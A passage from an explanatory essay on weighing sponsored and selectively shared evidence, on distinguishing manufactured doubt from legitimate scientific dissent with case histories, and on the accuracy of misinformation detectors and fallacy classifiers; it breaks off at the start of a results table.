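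The reader assumes that a study would find no harm 95% of the time if the product were safe and 20% of the time if it were harmful. Each study that finds no harm therefore favours safety by a factor of 0.95/0.2, or 4.75, and four of them together favour it by 4.75⁴, or about 500. If the reader started at 9 to 1 for harm, they would now wrongly put the chance of harm below 2%, even though every study was honest and the arithmetic was correct.

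If the reader saw all 20 studies, they would reach the opposite conclusion. Each of the 16 studies that detected harm favours harm by 0.8/0.05, or 16 to 1. Together they outweigh the other four by a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁶. That number isn't realistic, because studies often share methods and mistakes. Bayarri and colleagues also point out that a result that just reaches the usual 5% threshold favours an effect by at most about 2.5 to 1. But even if each of the 16 studies favoured harm by only 2.5 to 1, together they would outweigh the other four by thousands to one.

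The reader should have asked how probable it was that the lobby group could find four studies showing no harm, rather than how probable it was that these particular four would show none. If the product is safe, the group almost certainly could. If the product is harmful, the chance that at least four of 20 studies miss the harm is about 59%. For a group that always sends exactly four studies if it can, the factor in favour of safety is therefore 1/0.59, or about 1.7, and the reader's belief in harm should fall only from 90% to 84%. In a field with 40 studies, the factor would be about 1.03.

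The reader has to know how many studies exist to do this calculation, and so does a chatbot when a user sends it four citations. The chatbot should look for the other 16 studies before it changes its answer, whether or not today's models do this without being trained to.

### How selective sharing wins over time

Real policy makers also hear from scientists, so a propagandist has to outweigh them. Weatherall and colleagues simulate this situation. In their model, action B works slightly better than action A, but the propagandist forwards only the results that make B look worse.

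The scientists share their results either with everyone or with only two neighbours in a ring. Weatherall and colleagues analysed only the runs in which the scientists ended up at least 99% sure of the truth, so whenever policy makers got it wrong, the scientists had still reached the right conclusion.

Weatherall and colleagues describe the result as a tug of war in which the scientists pull policy makers towards the truth and the propagandist pulls them away. In one of their settings, 20 scientists run ten trials each, and B has a 55% success rate. If all 20 test B, an average study should multiply a policy maker's odds that B is better by about 1.2. But about five of the 20 studies in each round will record four or fewer successes, and each of those multiplies the odds by about 0.55 on average.

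If a policy maker hears from ten of the scientists, their results multiply the odds by about 7 in each round, while the propagandist's selection divides them by about 24, so the odds fall by more than two-thirds. If the policy maker hears from all 20, the scientists' results multiply the odds by about 55 and the propagandist's selection still divides them by about 24, so the odds more than double. The policy maker gets closer to the truth only in the second case, although the science is the same in both.

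When Weatherall and colleagues stopped policy makers from counting the same study twice, the propagandist became less effective but the pattern was similar.

The propagandist did better when B was only slightly better than A and when each study was small, because more studies then favored A by chance. Research on human health often has both problems. Adding scientists could also help the propagandist if policy makers still listened to the same number of them, because the extra studies mostly gave it more misleading results to choose from. Long scientific debates helped too, as long as the propagandist was influencing policy makers more than the scientists were. But other simulations suggest that scientists themselves are less likely to settle on a wrong answer if they take longer to agree.

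In another version, the propagandist runs its own experiments and publishes only the ones it likes. It doesn't falsify anything, but it can choose how to divide its trials. Suppose it can run 1,000 trials of B, which works 55% of the time. A single study of all 1,000 would have less than one chance in a thousand of making B look worse than A. If the propagandist ran 100 studies of ten trials each, about 26 would make B look worse. If it ran 1,000 studies of one trial each, it could publish about 450 failures and no successes.

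Weatherall and colleagues argue that a sponsor often does better to forward other people's studies than to produce its own, especially in a large field with a difficult question. Forwarding costs less, and readers can't dismiss the studies as industry research. A sponsor can also give more money to honest scientists whose methods or subjects already suit it. For example, drug companies funded trials that measured irregular heartbeats, which certain heart drugs did reduce. Later trials that counted deaths found that the drugs were killing patients. The tobacco industry also supported Wilhelm Hueper's sound research on asbestos and lung cancer, because it drew attention to a cause other than smoking.

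In the simulation, journalists who reported one result for each side in every round did less damage than the propagandist could. Policy makers who relied on them still moved towards the truth, but more slowly than if the journalists had picked two results at random.

### Sponsorship in published research

Medicine provides some of the best evidence of how sponsorship affects research outside a simulation, because many trials have tested similar products with different funding.

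Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review, combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. The risk ratios below show how many times as often each outcome occurred in the sponsored studies as in the others.

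| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Quality of evidence, where graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favoured the sponsor's product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | Moderate |
| Overall conclusions favoured the sponsor's product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | Low |
| Results on harms favoured the sponsor's product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | Very low |
| Conclusions agreed with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | |
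| Methods for keeping the treatment secret were satisfactory | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | |

If 50 out of 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would. The evidence on harms is too imprecise to support a conclusion. The reviewers found only one difference on the standard checks for bias, which was that sponsored studies were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. They concluded that these checks don't explain the industry bias.

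A risk ratio of 1.27 can't be converted directly into a Bayes factor, because it doesn't show whether the extra favourable results came from products that work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all drugs work, and that independent trials favour 80% of those that do and 20% of those that don't. A favourable independent trial then has a Bayes factor of 4. If sponsored trials favour 92% of the drugs that work and 35% of the rest, they produce 1.27 times as many favourable results overall, and a favourable sponsored trial has a Bayes factor of about 2.6. If all the extra favourable results came from drugs that don't work, the factor would be 1.7. In both cases the sponsored trial is weaker evidence than an independent one, but still much more informative than the manufacturer's objection in the earlier example.

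The Cochrane comparison can't rule out that companies simply fund trials of better drugs, or compare their drugs with weak alternatives. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) avoids this problem by comparing trials that tested the same antidepressants and antipsychotics against the same alternatives. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded only by Wyeth, but in only one of the three trials with other funding.

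Across all the trials, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer was a sponsor. Dosage, trial length and the kinds of patients enrolled explained little of the difference. Most of it seemed to arise because companies were much more likely to publish trials in which their own drug had done well. Oostrom estimates that publication bias could account for half to about 90% of the difference, depending on how many trials are missing. The estimates are uncertain and cover only psychiatric drugs, but they help explain why the standard checks found so little, since even a careful review of published trials reveals nothing about the unpublished ones.

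Food research shows a similar pattern on a smaller scale. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) discusses a study of papers on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. None of the 16 intervention studies paid for entirely by industry reported an unfavourable result, compared with seven of the 19 with mixed funding or none from industry. Chance alone would produce such a lopsided split less than 1% of the time, although the companies may have chosen to fund questions unlikely to embarrass them.

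Readers can only allow for an interest they know about. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, checked 295 papers on social media in leading journals against public records of funding, employment and collaboration. They found that 49% had recent ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X that fell under the journals' disclosure rules, but a reader could have identified only 20% from the papers themselves. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had such ties.

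A tie could be as slight as one author's earlier paper with a Microsoft employee, so these figures don't show that half the research is biased. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that ties were more common in papers on how users share misinformation than in papers on how platforms work. This would fit with companies funding convenient subjects, but the data can't show whether the money influenced the choice of topic. The study does show that a model can't treat "no competing interests" as proof of independence.

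### Is this the genetic fallacy?

Someone could object that giving less weight to an interested source commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by its origin instead of its merits. Who pays for a manufacturer's argument doesn't affect whether it is sound. If a company says that a toxicologist misplaced a decimal point, the right response is to check the calculation.

The objection is right about arguments that a reader can check. The reader should judge such an argument on its merits, whatever the company's motives. If the decimal point really is in the wrong place, the reader may have to become much less confident of harm. The Bayes factor of 0.95 applied only to the fact that the company objected, not to any evidence it offered.

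Readers often have to take somebody's word. A company says that its experts reviewed the data and found no cause for concern, or a lobby group says that four studies represent the research. The weight of such a claim depends partly on how often the source would make it if it were false. It would be a fallacy to conclude that the claim is false because of who made it. Discounting the source's word only brings the Bayes factor closer to 1, so the reader should believe roughly what the other evidence supports.

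A reader can check a published study's methods, but not the trials that the sponsor left out. Cochrane's results suggest that judging each study on its merits isn't enough, because standard checks can't detect all of the bias. But a reviewer who has marked a study down for a specific flaw shouldn't mark it down again for its funding if the funding matters only because it led to that flaw.

Reviewers can now make these judgements openly using a tool described by Lundh, Boutron and colleagues in *Development of a Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)*. Its questions help a reviewer decide whether there is "notable concern" about a trial's funders or its main academic researchers, and whether there is enough information to tell. The reviewer can then analyse trials with and without notable concern separately, or leave out those with notable concern and see whether the conclusion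 changes. Under TACIT, company funding alone is not a reason to dismiss a trial. The tool is still new, and Cochrane presented it to reviewers in a webinar, *How to address conflicts of interests in systematic reviews using TACIT* (2026).

A language model could check whether the conclusion changes when the sponsored trials are left out. If it stays the same, there is little reason to argue about their funding. If it changes, the user should know that the answer depends on how much they trust the sponsor.

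### When a sponsored study deserves full weight

Oostrom cites an estimate that industry funds 70% of clinical trials. A model that applied blanket scepticism and ignored every industry-funded trial would know very little about most medicines. A sponsored study deserves as much weight as an independent one of the same size and design if the sponsor had little opportunity to influence or hide the result.

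Preregistration removes some of that opportunity. Researchers enter a trial in a public registry before they enrol patients, and ideally state which outcomes they will measure and how they will analyse them. This makes it harder to switch to a more flattering outcome later. Readers can also look up how many trials exist, which was missing when the lobby group sent its four studies.

Oostrom found that the effect of sponsorship was smaller in preregistered trials, and that it shrank after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require registration. Other rules and habits were changing at the same time, so registration may not explain the whole decline. Decker and Ottaviani (2023), in *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, studied pre-approval drug trials and found that those that weren't preregistered showed a sudden jump in the number of results just past the threshold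 for statistical significance. Honestly reported results should be spread smoothly across that threshold, so a jump suggests that some researchers adjusted their analyses or left out results that narrowly missed it.

Registration doesn't help if nobody reports the results. Oostrom looked up 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, and only 23% had results in the collection of trials under study. When a sponsor promotes one trial, a model should therefore check whether the sponsor has also reported its other registered trials of the same product.

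Open data lets other people repeat the analysis. Under CONSORT (2025), a checklist for reporting randomised trials, researchers should state where readers can find the protocol, analysis plan, individual participant data and computer code, and what part the funders played in designing, running and analysing the trial. A statement that data are available offers little protection until someone unconnected with the sponsor has used them. When outside researchers obtained the raw data from a GlaxoSmithKline trial of the antidepressant paroxetine, they found that the drug was no better than a placebo on any of the outcomes chosen in advance, and that the published account had played down serious harms.

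Neither registration nor open data can correct a badly chosen question. The trials of heart drugs could have met both conditions and still measured heartbeats instead of deaths. Independent replication is a better safeguard, provided that the new team chooses its own outcomes and comparison treatment, because a team that only copies the sponsor's design may repeat the sponsor's mistake. Replication matters most for older research, because few trials from the 1980s and 1990s were registered and the companies that ran them may no longer have the data.

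## Mistaking legitimate dissent for a campaign

Honest scientists use many of the same tactics as sponsors of manufactured doubt. A person or program that looks only for tactics will therefore flag some dissenters who are right, and others who are wrong but sincere, as part of a campaign.

### Dissenters who looked like deniers

For much of the twentieth century, doctors blamed stomach ulcers on acid. Researchers had once pursued the rival hypothesis that bacteria caused them, and many historians think a large study in 1954 ended that work, as Šešelja and Straßer describe in *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease*. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) searched the medical literature from the decade before that study and found that most researchers had already dropped the idea.

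In 1982 two Australians, the pathologist Robin Warren and the trainee physician Barry Marshall, grew a spiral bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, from patients' stomachs. They later argued that it caused ulcers. They published methods that other hospitals could repeat, and their theory, unlike the acid theory, predicted that ulcers would stop coming back if antibiotics killed the bacterium. A model that looked for campaign tactics might still have classed them as unqualified outsiders, because neither was a prominent ulcer specialist. In 1984 Marshall drank a culture of the bacterium and gave himself an inflamed stomach, which the model might have classed as a publicity stunt.

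Trials confirmed the prediction. In February 1994 a panel convened by the U.S. National Institutes of Health concluded in *Helicobacter pylori in peptic ulcer disease* that infected ulcer patients need antimicrobial drugs as well as acid-reducing drugs. BioWorld, a trade news service, noted that the panel relied on data that had long been available. A fair judge in 1984 should have called the question open, since most infected people never get an ulcer. Financial interests also favored the old view, because acid-reducing drugs were among the best-selling medicines in the world.

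The dispute over how COVID-19 spreads moved faster. On 28 March 2020 WHO said on Twitter that the disease was "NOT airborne". That July Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton published an appeal, supported by 239 scientists, asking health authorities to take airborne spread seriously. Many of the supporters were engineers and physicists, and climate deniers had also used long lists of signatures from people in other fields. But here the signatories' expertise was relevant, because the question was partly how far small droplets travel in indoor air. The dissenters could also point to a choir rehearsal in Washington State in March, after which 53 of the 61 people present fell ill. Large droplets are hard to reconcile with that pattern because they drop to the floor within a metre or two. No single experiment settled the matter, but outbreak investigations accumulated, and by the end of 2021 WHO was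 calling the virus airborne.

Saccharin is the hardest case for a detector, because an industry really was running a campaign. In March 1977 the U.S. Food and Drug Administration proposed to ban the sweetener after a Canadian study found bladder tumours in rats. A trade group, the Calorie Control Council, bought newspaper advertisements ridiculing the study because a person would have to drink hundreds of cans of diet soda a day to match the dose. The argument was weak because toxicologists deliberately use high doses to make rare effects visible in small groups of animals. Congress delayed the ban that November and required a warning label.

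The industry's better argument was that the rat result might not apply to people. Researchers could test this by studying people, and a British group had already found no excess of bladder cancer deaths among people with diabetes, who used a lot of saccharin. A much larger American study in 1980 found no overall increase either. Laboratory work later showed that high doses make crystals form in rats' urine and injure the bladder, which doesn't happen in humans. In 2000 the U.S. National Toxicology Program took saccharin off its list of carcinogens, and Congress removed the label. Someone who correctly identified the industry's tactics in 1977 could not have told from them whether saccharin causes cancer in people.

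The origin of COVID-19 is different because it remains unresolved. In February 2020, 27 scientists published a statement in *The Lancet* condemning "conspiracy theories" that the virus did not have a natural origin. Peter Daszak, who had helped to organise the statement, led a group that had funded research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, but the journal did not tell readers about this connection until June 2021. In February 2021, Facebook began removing claims that the virus was man-made. It stopped that May, after 18 scientists had argued in *Science* that both a natural and a laboratory origin remained viable.

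Some versions of the laboratory theory, such as a deliberate bioweapon, had almost no evidence. But an accident was a reasonable possibility from the start, because the outbreak began in a city where scientists studied bat coronaviruses, nobody had found an infected animal, and the original SARS virus had escaped from a Beijing laboratory in 2004. Many virologists now favour an animal origin, partly because early cases clustered around a market that sold live animals. In January 2025 the CIA judged a laboratory origin more likely, with low confidence. That June a WHO advisory group judged that the evidence favoured an animal origin but said it couldn't rule out a laboratory origin without records that China had not shared. Even if the dissenters turn out to be wrong about the virus's origin, they were right that others had dismissed the question too early.

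Critics had spent years telling journalists not to give climate deniers equal time, and Elliott suggests this probably encouraged reporters to look for a consensus on the virus and repeat it. A model trained on examples of false balance could learn to make the same mistake.

In all of these disputes, the dissenters made a specific claim that new evidence could count against. Making such a claim is a useful sign of legitimate dissent but a poor guide to who is right. These cases are famous because the dissenters won, or at least weren't refuted. In 1989, by contrast, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons said they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature, and most laboratories that tried to repeat the result failed. Fleischmann and Pons were almost certainly wrong, but that doesn't make their claim a doubt campaign.

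### Two disputes that remain open

Manufacturers have used the chemical bisphenol A (BPA) in hard plastics and the linings of food cans. It can mimic the hormone oestrogen, which makes it an endocrine disruptor. Scientists disagree about whether typical exposure harms people. Abboud's history of the endocrine disruptor concept describes growing dissent in 1995 and "entrenched dissensus" from 1997 to 2018.

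Each side of the dispute over endocrine disruptors has accused the other of bad faith. The United Nations Environment Programme and WHO published a report on these chemicals in 2013. When industry-sponsored scientists criticised it, Bergman et al. (2015) replied that the critics were manufacturing doubt. On the other side, an opinion article in Quillette (2025) lists the oestrogenic effects of BPA among scares that "turned out to be nothing" once researchers had done larger and better studies.

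Public agencies disagree about how much BPA is safe to consume, so it is too confident to say that only industry defends the chemical. In April 2023 the European Food Safety Authority cut the daily intake it considers safe to 0.2 billionths of a gram per kilogram of body weight, 20,000 times less than its previous limit. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment reviewed the evidence and set a limit 1,000 times higher than the European one. The agencies differed partly over whether a change in the immune cells of mice is a sign of harm in people.

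The other open dispute concerns Lyme disease, a bacterial infection that ticks spread. Doctors usually treat it with 10 to 28 days of antibiotics. According to the mainstream view, which Elliott describes, relatively few patients have lasting symptoms afterwards, and most of those probably have another condition, such as chronic fatigue syndrome. Dissenting patients, doctors and researchers estimate that perhaps 10–20% of patients have lasting symptoms. Many of these dissenters suspect that the infection persists and that much longer courses of antibiotics sometimes help.

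Most experts read the randomised trials as showing no benefit from longer treatment, which can have serious side effects, especially when given intravenously. The dissenters reply that the trials were too small, enrolled people who had already taken a lot of antibiotics, and tested one drug at a time, although doctors who offer this treatment often combine several. Some trials did find that fatigue improved for a while. The dissenters also cite patients who recovered dramatically, but this is weaker evidence because those patients might have improved without the drugs.

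Leading specialists in Lyme disease have called the dissenting view "antiscientific, baseless and unethical", and the dissenters have questioned the specialists' motives too. In 2006 Connecticut's attorney general began to investigate whether the panel that wrote the main American treatment guidelines had conflicts of interest. Under a settlement, a new panel screened for such conflicts reviewed the guidelines. It upheld every recommendation in 2010, but many dissenters remained unconvinced.

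### Bringing out the value judgements

Elliott proposes that, in difficult cases like these, people should stop trying to judge whether the dissenters are acting in good faith and instead look for the value judgements on which the two sides differ. Elliott uses *value judgement* to mean a choice that involves weighing desirable things against each other instead of following a fixed rule. Anyone assessing long-term antibiotics for Lyme disease has to make such choices, and honest people can differ on how much individual recoveries count compared with randomised trials, whether a temporary improvement in fatigue matters, and how much the trials' flaws weaken their evidence.

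Once the choices are explicit, there are several ways to handle them. One is to separate believing a claim from acting on it or investigating it. A doctor may doubt that long-term antibiotics work and still discuss them with a severely ill patient for whom everything else has failed. A research funder could pay for another trial while an insurer declines to pay for the treatment. Another is to mention the disagreement without exaggerating it. Elliott's example is the NIH website, which stated in 2018 that several trials had shown no benefit from additional intravenous antibiotics and that some people had challenged the interpretation.

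A third way is to bring the two sides together. In 2016 the U.S. Congress created a working group on tick-borne diseases, with seven members from government agencies and seven from the public, including patients. Elliott acknowledges that whoever chooses the members of such a group can influence its decisions. Maxim and van der Sluijs (2018), in *Quality of epidemiological studies*, offer a more systematic method, which maps where experts' judgements of a study's quality differ instead of asking a committee for one verdict. They tested it with ten experts, using BPA as the case.

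Elliott accepts that the proposal isn't designed for disputes driven mainly by corruption or error, and that mentioning a dissenting view can make it seem more plausible than it is. It is also hard to decide where to use the proposal. Elliott finds value judgements even in arguments against evolution, so their presence doesn't show that a dispute is reasonable, and someone still has to assess the evidence. Desperation can affect which risks are worth taking, but whether antibiotics relieve lasting symptoms is a factual question that doesn't depend on how desperate the patient is.

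The proposal is practical for a language model because it requires no knowledge of anyone's motives. A model can identify from published papers that one side relies on trials and the other on patients' experiences, even if it can't tell who is sincere.

### Manufactured consensus

Pressure to agree can also distort a debate. McIlroy-Young, Öberg and Leopold (2021), in *The manufacturing of consensus*, held two focus groups on endocrine disruptors, one with scientists from each side. One group discussed how hard it is to understand the effects of these chemicals on hormones in the environment, and industry's influence on regulation, while the other discussed obstacles to getting science into policy efficiently. McIlroy-Young and colleagues concluded that both groups had sound concerns, but that each used stereotypes to discredit the other and presented its own side as the only proper adviser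 to regulators.

They call this manufacturing consensus. Elliott uses *manufactured consensus* to mean claiming that scientists agree when reasonable opposing views exist. McIlroy-Young and colleagues blame the way governments take advice. If officials expect agreement on a question with large uncertainties, scientists who want to be heard have a reason to push their opponents out. This explanation doesn't require anyone to be dishonest, though two focus groups can't show how common the problem is.

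A sponsor can misuse the charge. In 1960, a cigarette company could have accused doctors of manufacturing a consensus about lung cancer. But the doctors' agreement rested on evidence from several independent teams, whereas the statement in *The Lancet* appeared before anyone had had much time to investigate where the virus came from.

### How many honest dissenters a good detector accuses

Even a detector that is usually right will wrongly flag many honest claims if campaigns are rare. If 50 of 1,000 dissenting claims come from doubt campaigns, a detector that flags 90% of those and 10% of the honest ones will flag 45 campaign claims and 95 honest ones.

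| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a campaign | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Honest | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

*Recall* is the share of campaign claims that the program flags, here 45 out of 50, or 90%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of honest claims that it flags, here 95 out of 950, or 10%. *Precision* is the share of flagged claims that come from campaigns, here 45 out of 140, or 32%, so about two-thirds of the program's accusations would be false.

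The Bayes factor gives the same answer. A campaign claim is nine times as likely to be flagged as an honest one, but the odds of a campaign were only 1 to 19 before the flag, so they rise only to 9 to 19.

Accuracy, the share of all claims that the program classifies correctly, does not reveal the problem. The program is 90% accurate here, but one that never flagged anything would score 95%. A test with equal numbers of campaign and honest claims would not reveal the problem either. On 500 of each, the program would flag 450 campaign claims and 50 honest ones, for a precision of 90%. Reporting that figure would badly mislead anyone who planned to use the program on ordinary questions.

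The 5% in this example is invented. Nobody knows the true figure, because successful campaigns stay hidden, and the true figure must also vary by subject. A detector would have been right much more often about statements on smoking in 1965 than on ulcers in 1985.

### Sensitivity and threshold

Developers can reduce false accusations by making the program better at telling campaigns from honest dissent, or by making it more reluctant to accuse anyone. *Signal detection theory* distinguishes between these two approaches.

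Imagine that the program gives every claim a suspicion score. Campaign claims score higher on average, but the scores of both kinds are spread out in bell-shaped curves that overlap. The *response threshold* is the score above which the program flags a claim. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. (Doctors use "sensitivity" for what is here called recall.) If the curves have the same width, the formula is

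d′ = z(recall) − z(false-positive rate),

where z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. For 90% it is 1.28 and for 10% it is −1.28, so the program's d′ is 2.56.

Now suppose the developers raise the threshold until the program flags only 1% of honest claims. With d′ still at 2.56, its recall would fall to 59%. Out of the same 1,000 claims, it would flag about 30 from campaigns and 9 or 10 honest ones, so precision would rise from 32% to about 76%. But it would miss 20 campaign claims instead of 5. To make fewer mistakes of both kinds, the developers would have to raise d′, which usually takes better information, such as funding records.

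A change in threshold can easily look like an improvement in skill. Suppose a training course raises the share of false headlines that people recognise from 60% to 75%, but also raises the share of true headlines they wrongly reject from 20% to 34%. Their d′, a measure of how well they tell true headlines from false ones, is about 1.1 both before and after, so the course has only made them more suspicious of headlines in general.

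### Does learning to spot manipulation help?

Psychologists have argued about this problem. Many of their experiments use *Bad News*, an online game that over a million people have played. Players run a fake news business and gain followers by impersonating people, stirring up emotion, spreading conspiracy theories and using other manipulation techniques. The idea, known as *inoculation*, is that a weak dose of these techniques will help people resist them later.

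Early studies found that players trusted false headlines less after the game. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five studies of *Bad News* and a similar game. It separated discrimination (sensitivity in the sense above) from the general tendency to call things false. Where the true and false items were comparable, players had become more suspicious of both and no better at telling them apart.

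In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in new data. Four teams of Canadian students ran versions of an earlier experiment with more true tweets than the original, testing 353 participants in total. Among people who played the game, belief in false tweets fell by 0.58 standard deviations and belief in true ones by 0.51. A control group played *Tetris* instead, and the two groups ended up equally good at telling true tweets from false ones.

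A study of 1,002 participants in India found a clear improvement in discrimination. But everyone saw the same headlines before the game and the same different set after it, so the second set may have been easier. In *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham repeated the experiment with 150 Indian participants and swapped the sets for half of them. They found no significant change in discrimination or suspicion. Each set had only two true headlines, so the measurement is fairly rough.

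The method's defenders have answered in two ways. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed the games, accepted that players might become too sceptical. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, they tried to fix this with an exercise after the game in which players rated some headlines and learned which of their ratings were wrong. In six experiments, players who received feedback were better at telling real news from misinformation than those who didn't. In the four run inside the games, this was mainly because they judged real news more accurately.

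The second reply disputes the criticism itself. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) combined 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved discrimination without making people more suspicious in general. The cognitive scientist Tom Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, found this fairly persuasive but pointed out that all 33 experiments came from the defenders' research group. If the experiments share a flaw, such as false headlines that are unrealistically easy to recognise, combining them doesn't remove it.

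*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a separate analysis of 30 experiments with 30,530 participants, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Inoculation and media literacy training made people stricter but no better at telling misinformation from accurate information. Paying people for correct answers did make them better at it, without making them stricter, which suggests that some people can already tell the difference but don't usually try hard enough.

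Other ways of fighting misinformation can have the same side effect. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. In the United States and Poland, most of these lowered belief in true claims as well as false ones, and so did versions the researchers had designed to avoid the problem. The effects in the United States had disappeared a week later.

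Extra suspicion matters more because people, on average, aren't too trusting to begin with. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 67 articles covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries and found that people were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true. Half or more of the headlines in such studies are often false, whereas most of what people read in everyday life is true. A habit of doubting everything will therefore cause more mistakes outside the laboratory than in it.

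The evidence doesn't yet show whether inoculation by itself improves discrimination, though feedback that includes true examples seems to help. Most of these studies also used news headlines. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* is an exception. It tested several kinds of inoculation, and one that focused on accuracy made people slightly better at recognising false statements in favour of delaying climate action, without meaningfully changing how well they judged true statements. Even if inoculation worked perfectly on headlines, it might not work on doubt campaigns. Someone who had learned to spot trolling and impersonation would find nothing wrong with a tobacco company's grant for honest research on heredity, because it involves neither.

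### Who is harmed by each mistake

A false accusation harms the dissenter. Doctors who prescribe long-term antibiotics for Lyme disease say that medical boards have threatened their licences. The harm to the public can be greater. Ulcer patients took acid-reducing drugs for years when a short course of antibiotics could have cured many of them, and people sat in badly ventilated rooms in 2020 because they had heard that the coronavirus wasn't airborne. In 1977 saccharin was the only artificial sweetener on the American market, so a ban would have affected people with diabetes as well as the manufacturers. Elliott adds that scientists who worry constantly about misinformation may stop listening to non-specialists, some of whom know useful things about their own illnesses or neighbourhoods.

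If nobody recognises a campaign, the public bears most of the harm, which can far exceed the harm from any false accusation, as it did with tobacco. A model that corrects the false claim prevents much of this harm, even without naming who spread the doubt. But its users then have one less reason to be careful about the same sponsor's next claim.

The relative size of these harms determines how sure a model should be before it calls a doubt manufactured. If a false accusation is three times as bad as missing a campaign, the model should accuse only when the probability of a campaign is above 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. The flag in the example above, which is right 32% of the time, would then justify only a search for funding records. If missing a campaign were three times as bad as a false accusation, the threshold would be 25% and the flag alone would be enough. The higher threshold seems much closer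 to right, because a chatbot may repeat the same accusation to everyone who asks about a dispute, and it can correct a false claim without accusing anyone.

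## Training models to spot misleading arguments in text

Several research groups have trained language models to recognise misleading arguments from their wording. Such detectors are easy to build because they need only texts that people have labelled, not funding records or internal documents. Much of the work concerns climate change, where contrarian websites provide plenty of examples.

### Two ways to label one sentence

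Researchers can label a climate text by what it claims or by the flaw in its argument. CARDS (Computer Assisted Recognition of Denial and Skepticism), which Travis Coan and colleagues published in 2021, sorts claims into five broad categories: global warming isn't happening, people aren't causing it, its effects aren't bad, solutions won't work, and climate scientists or campaigners can't be trusted. Each category contains narrower claims, such as "ice isn't melting".

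FLICC, which grew out of the five techniques of denial, labels the faulty reasoning in a text, whereas CARDS labels the claim. *Detecting Fallacies in Climate Misinformation* (Zanartu, Cook and colleagues, 2024) applied both schemes to the same texts, using a version of FLICC with 12 fallacies. One example is "Sea ice is setting records this year," which CARDS labels as the claim that ice isn't melting. To find the fallacy, the researchers wrote out the whole argument: Arctic sea ice hasn't changed much lately, ice that is stable in the short term is fine in the long term, and so Arctic sea ice is fine. The second step, which the writer left unstated, is wrong because the ice has declined over decades, so the FLICC label is cherry picking.

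Both labels depend on how somebody reads the sentence. A scientist reporting a record low could have written the same seven words.

Texts with the same CARDS label can contain different fallacies, which need different replies. One writer denies that carbon dioxide warms the planet because ice cores show that carbon dioxide levels rose after temperatures did. Another denies it because the gas makes up only 0.038% of the atmosphere. The first writer offers a false choice, since warming and carbon dioxide can each increase the other. The second misrepresents the chemistry, because small amounts of a substance can have large effects.

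### Training and scoring a classifier

Zanartu and colleagues built classifiers, which are programs that sort texts into categories, by further training existing language models on 1,796 labelled texts. For each text, a model assigns a probability to every fallacy, and the training procedure then adjusts the model to raise the probability of the correct label. The researchers used another 457 texts to choose settings and to decide when to stop training, because a model trained for too long starts to memorise its examples. They kept 256 texts for the final test.

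Their best classifier, based on Microsoft's DeBERTa model, learned mostly from the texts it classified poorly. The training rule multiplied the usual penalty for each text by (1 − p)⁴, where p was the probability the model gave to the correct label. At p = 0.3 the multiplier is 0.24, but at p = 0.9 it is 0.0001, so the model learns almost nothing more from that text.

Accuracy can hide poor results on individual fallacies, so researchers also report the *F1 score*, which combines precision and recall:

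F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of texts that correctly received a label, FP the number that received it wrongly, and FN the number that should have received it but didn't. For example, the test set had 22 conspiracy theories, and OpenAI's GPT-4 applied that label to 38 texts, 20 of them correctly. That gives 18 false positives, 2 false negatives and an F1 of 40/60, or 0.67. A perfect score is 1. *Macro F1* is the plain average of the F1 scores for all the categories, so a fallacy with seven examples counts as much as one with 37.

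### Twelve fallacies in 256 texts

The trained classifier identified the correct fallacy in 74% of the test texts, compared with 32% for GPT-4 and 21% for Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. Labeling every text "ad hominem", the most common label, would have scored 14%.

This comparison is now mostly of historical interest because both chatbots are long out of date. They also received only a list of fallacy names, with no definitions or examples. Gemini labeled 158 of the 256 texts "oversimplification", a label that fits many bad arguments. The trained classifier may have done better largely because it was trained on examples of how these researchers used their labels.

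Some fallacies were easier to detect than others, as measured by F1 score. Zanartu and colleagues distinguish structural fallacies, which a reader can see in the form of the argument, from those that require background knowledge.

| Fallacy | Type | Test texts | F1, trained classifier | F1, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
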